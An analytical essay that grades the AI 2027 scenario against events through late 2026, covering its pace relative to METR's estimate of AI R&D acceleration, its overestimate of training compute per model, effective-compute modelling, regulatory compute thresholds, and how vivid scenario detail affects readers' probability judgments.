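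In the story, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within 2027. At 65% of the story's pace, counting from April 2025, this transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute and research staff to slow. Adjusting the 65% estimate for this slowdown with the AI Futures Model gave a transition from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

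A constant pace was already a doubtful assumption by late 2026. In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration. Thezvi puts this several months ahead of the AI 2027 timeline. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo had rated AI's help with research as behind schedule.

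The comparison is inexact because METR's factor of two compares Anthropic with its own past, while the story's multipliers compare a company using AI with the same company working without it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Still, a planner who moved every date back because of the 65% grade would have some reason to move them forward again.

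Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters, the public and AI experts all expected slower progress over the previous 18 months than occurred, and that for the most part only the leaders of AI companies expected slightly too much. AI 2027 also overestimated the pace, but its error of a quarter to a third is small compared with many of the forecasting errors described earlier.

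### Better AI from smaller training runs

The scenario's largest known error is in how much compute it assumes for training each model. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. In the story, Agent-1 finishes training in February 2026 after 4 × 10²⁷ operations, at least forty times as many. Agent-2 is still in training at the end of 2026 and is set to use 2 × 10²⁸ operations.

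The word "most" allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training compute from public data, notes in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, that Anthropic's largest models could have used more without contradicting the statement. If one of them used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure he considers for Fable 5.0, Agent-1 would still have used 13 times as much. OpenAI may also train with more compute than Anthropic does. But Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess in February, which they called extremely uncertain, was that no company had used substantially more training compute than OpenAI used for GPT-4.5, released in early 2025.

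A shortage of chips or power can't explain the gap. At 40% utilisation, about 29,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. They would draw 49 MW, around a twentieth of the capacity of Anthropic's largest site in March 2026. The million chips in the earlier example could do the same work in three days.

Companies also built at least as much data centre capacity as the story assumed. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026, compared with roughly 4 GW for OpenBrain in the supplement. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts, very close to OpenBrain's 10 GW.

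So the total compute was about right, but it was divided wrongly among its uses. Dean gives the leading company an average of 4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, enough for about 4 × 10²⁸ operations, and assigns 40% of them to training runs. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations would use 0.25% of the company's total, and twenty such models would use only 5%. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments and producing synthetic data use so much of it.

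The story includes this shift, but at a later date. Dean forecasts that research experiments will grow from 6% of compute in 2026 to 35% at the end of 2027, when training runs will have fallen to 20%. The supplement also assumes no large pretraining runs in 2027. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) Anthropic, however, has scheduled a large pretraining run for January 2027, after postponing it by at least six weeks for safety work.

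### Can a scenario still infer capability from compute?

Many scenarios and models, including GATE, use effective compute, which is hardware multiplied by software efficiency. If physical compute is forty times lower than assumed, efficiency has to be forty times higher to produce the same AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that efficiency grows about sixfold a year, so a fortyfold gain would take about two years. The story underestimates efficiency by less than a factor of forty, because capabilities in early 2026 also lagged behind the story. Measuring how much less would require a common scale for real and fictional models.

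A modeller who kept the old efficiency estimate but entered the true size of training runs would conclude that the AI of late 2026 couldn't exist. The reverse inference also fails, since outsiders who estimated Claude's training compute from its abilities generally guessed too high, according to Anthropic.

Treating the two factors as independent is also a problem because some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In his invented example, a new architecture makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A scenario writer therefore can't just multiply an efficiency gain measured at one scale by the compute of a run a hundred times larger.

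As an input, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, reflects better algorithms, which compute alone does not, but it misses what later training adds. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for three successive Claude Sonnet models, which had almost identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and its GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 had the better loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi reads OpenAI's data as showing that almost all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining.

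A scenario therefore needs separate assumptions for a company's total compute, the size of its largest training run, and what its AI can do. Total compute affects electricity demand and the pace of research. The size of the largest run matters mainly for rules that depend on it, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ for large developers. Kaplan thinks a developer working at full speed might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one run.

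The same assumption affects scenarios about international agreements. As backslashN points out, a proposal called Plan A would publish algorithmic advances on the grounds that governments could monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. If small clusters are enough, the scenario loses its main safeguard. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need, which can't be determined from Kaplan's figures.

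### Should the numbers generate the story or check it?

When a model generates the story, every date follows from stated assumptions, so anyone can change an assumption and see which events move. But any flaws in the model also end up in the story. If the team had generated the story from the original timelines model, an arbitrary 10% figure would have determined much of its schedule.

Using numbers only as a check lets the story include things that no model covers, such as how a government reacts to a theft. But a check is useful only if the story can fail it. Kokotajlo says that the team would have rewritten the story if the timelines model had made 2027 look implausible. The model would rarely have done so, because its most likely date stays in 2026 even when AI starts from 15-nanosecond tasks. The team also hadn't said in advance how low the probability of 2027 had to fall before they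 would move the date, and when Kokotajlo's median did move, the effort of rewriting was a reason not to change the story.

The best approach probably differs between the parts of a scenario. Chips, power and spending follow undisputed equations, so a model should generate those numbers and the story should use them. This worked well for AI 2027, whose hardware figures have held up better than its training runs. Experts dispute the equations that determine the date of a breakthrough, so a writer would do better to choose that date openly, run several models with different structures, and report the probability of that date under each one.

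### Does vivid detail make a scenario seem likelier?

The classic evidence comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In 1982 they asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the probability of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union the following year. Another group estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The average estimate was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second, so adding a cause made the event seem more than three times as probable, even though a break after an invasion is less likely than a break for any reason.

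Imagining a future can also change what people do. In another 1982 study, by Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter, some householders heard about the benefits of cable television and others imagined themselves enjoying it. About 20% of the first group later subscribed, compared with 47% of the second.

Neither experiment tested anything like a long scenario with footnotes. Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters each saw only one version, and people make the mistake less often when they can compare both versions, or when the question asks how many cases out of a hundred. Cialdini and others later found that imagining an illness made people think it less likely when its symptoms were hard to picture. A detailed account of superintelligence might seem far-fetched to some readers for the same reason. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismissed AI 2027 as a work of fiction, according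 to tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*, a Croatian article based on a Guardian report.

Nobody seems to have tested how AI 2027 itself changed readers' estimates, but there are signs that readers at least remembered the date. Observer still calls 2027 the "prophesied AGI moment" in an article that mentions the authors' uncertainty.

The detail has also been useful because it let Lifland and Kokotajlo grade their story, which gave a benchmark score for mid-2025 and a revenue figure for the end of that year. No one will be able to grade the British government's adoption scores in the same way. A scenario writer can keep that advantage and reduce the risk of misleading readers by printing a probability beside each major date. AI 2027 could have given its authors' probability of automated coding by the end of 2027 on the first page, where they eventually had to add a correction.
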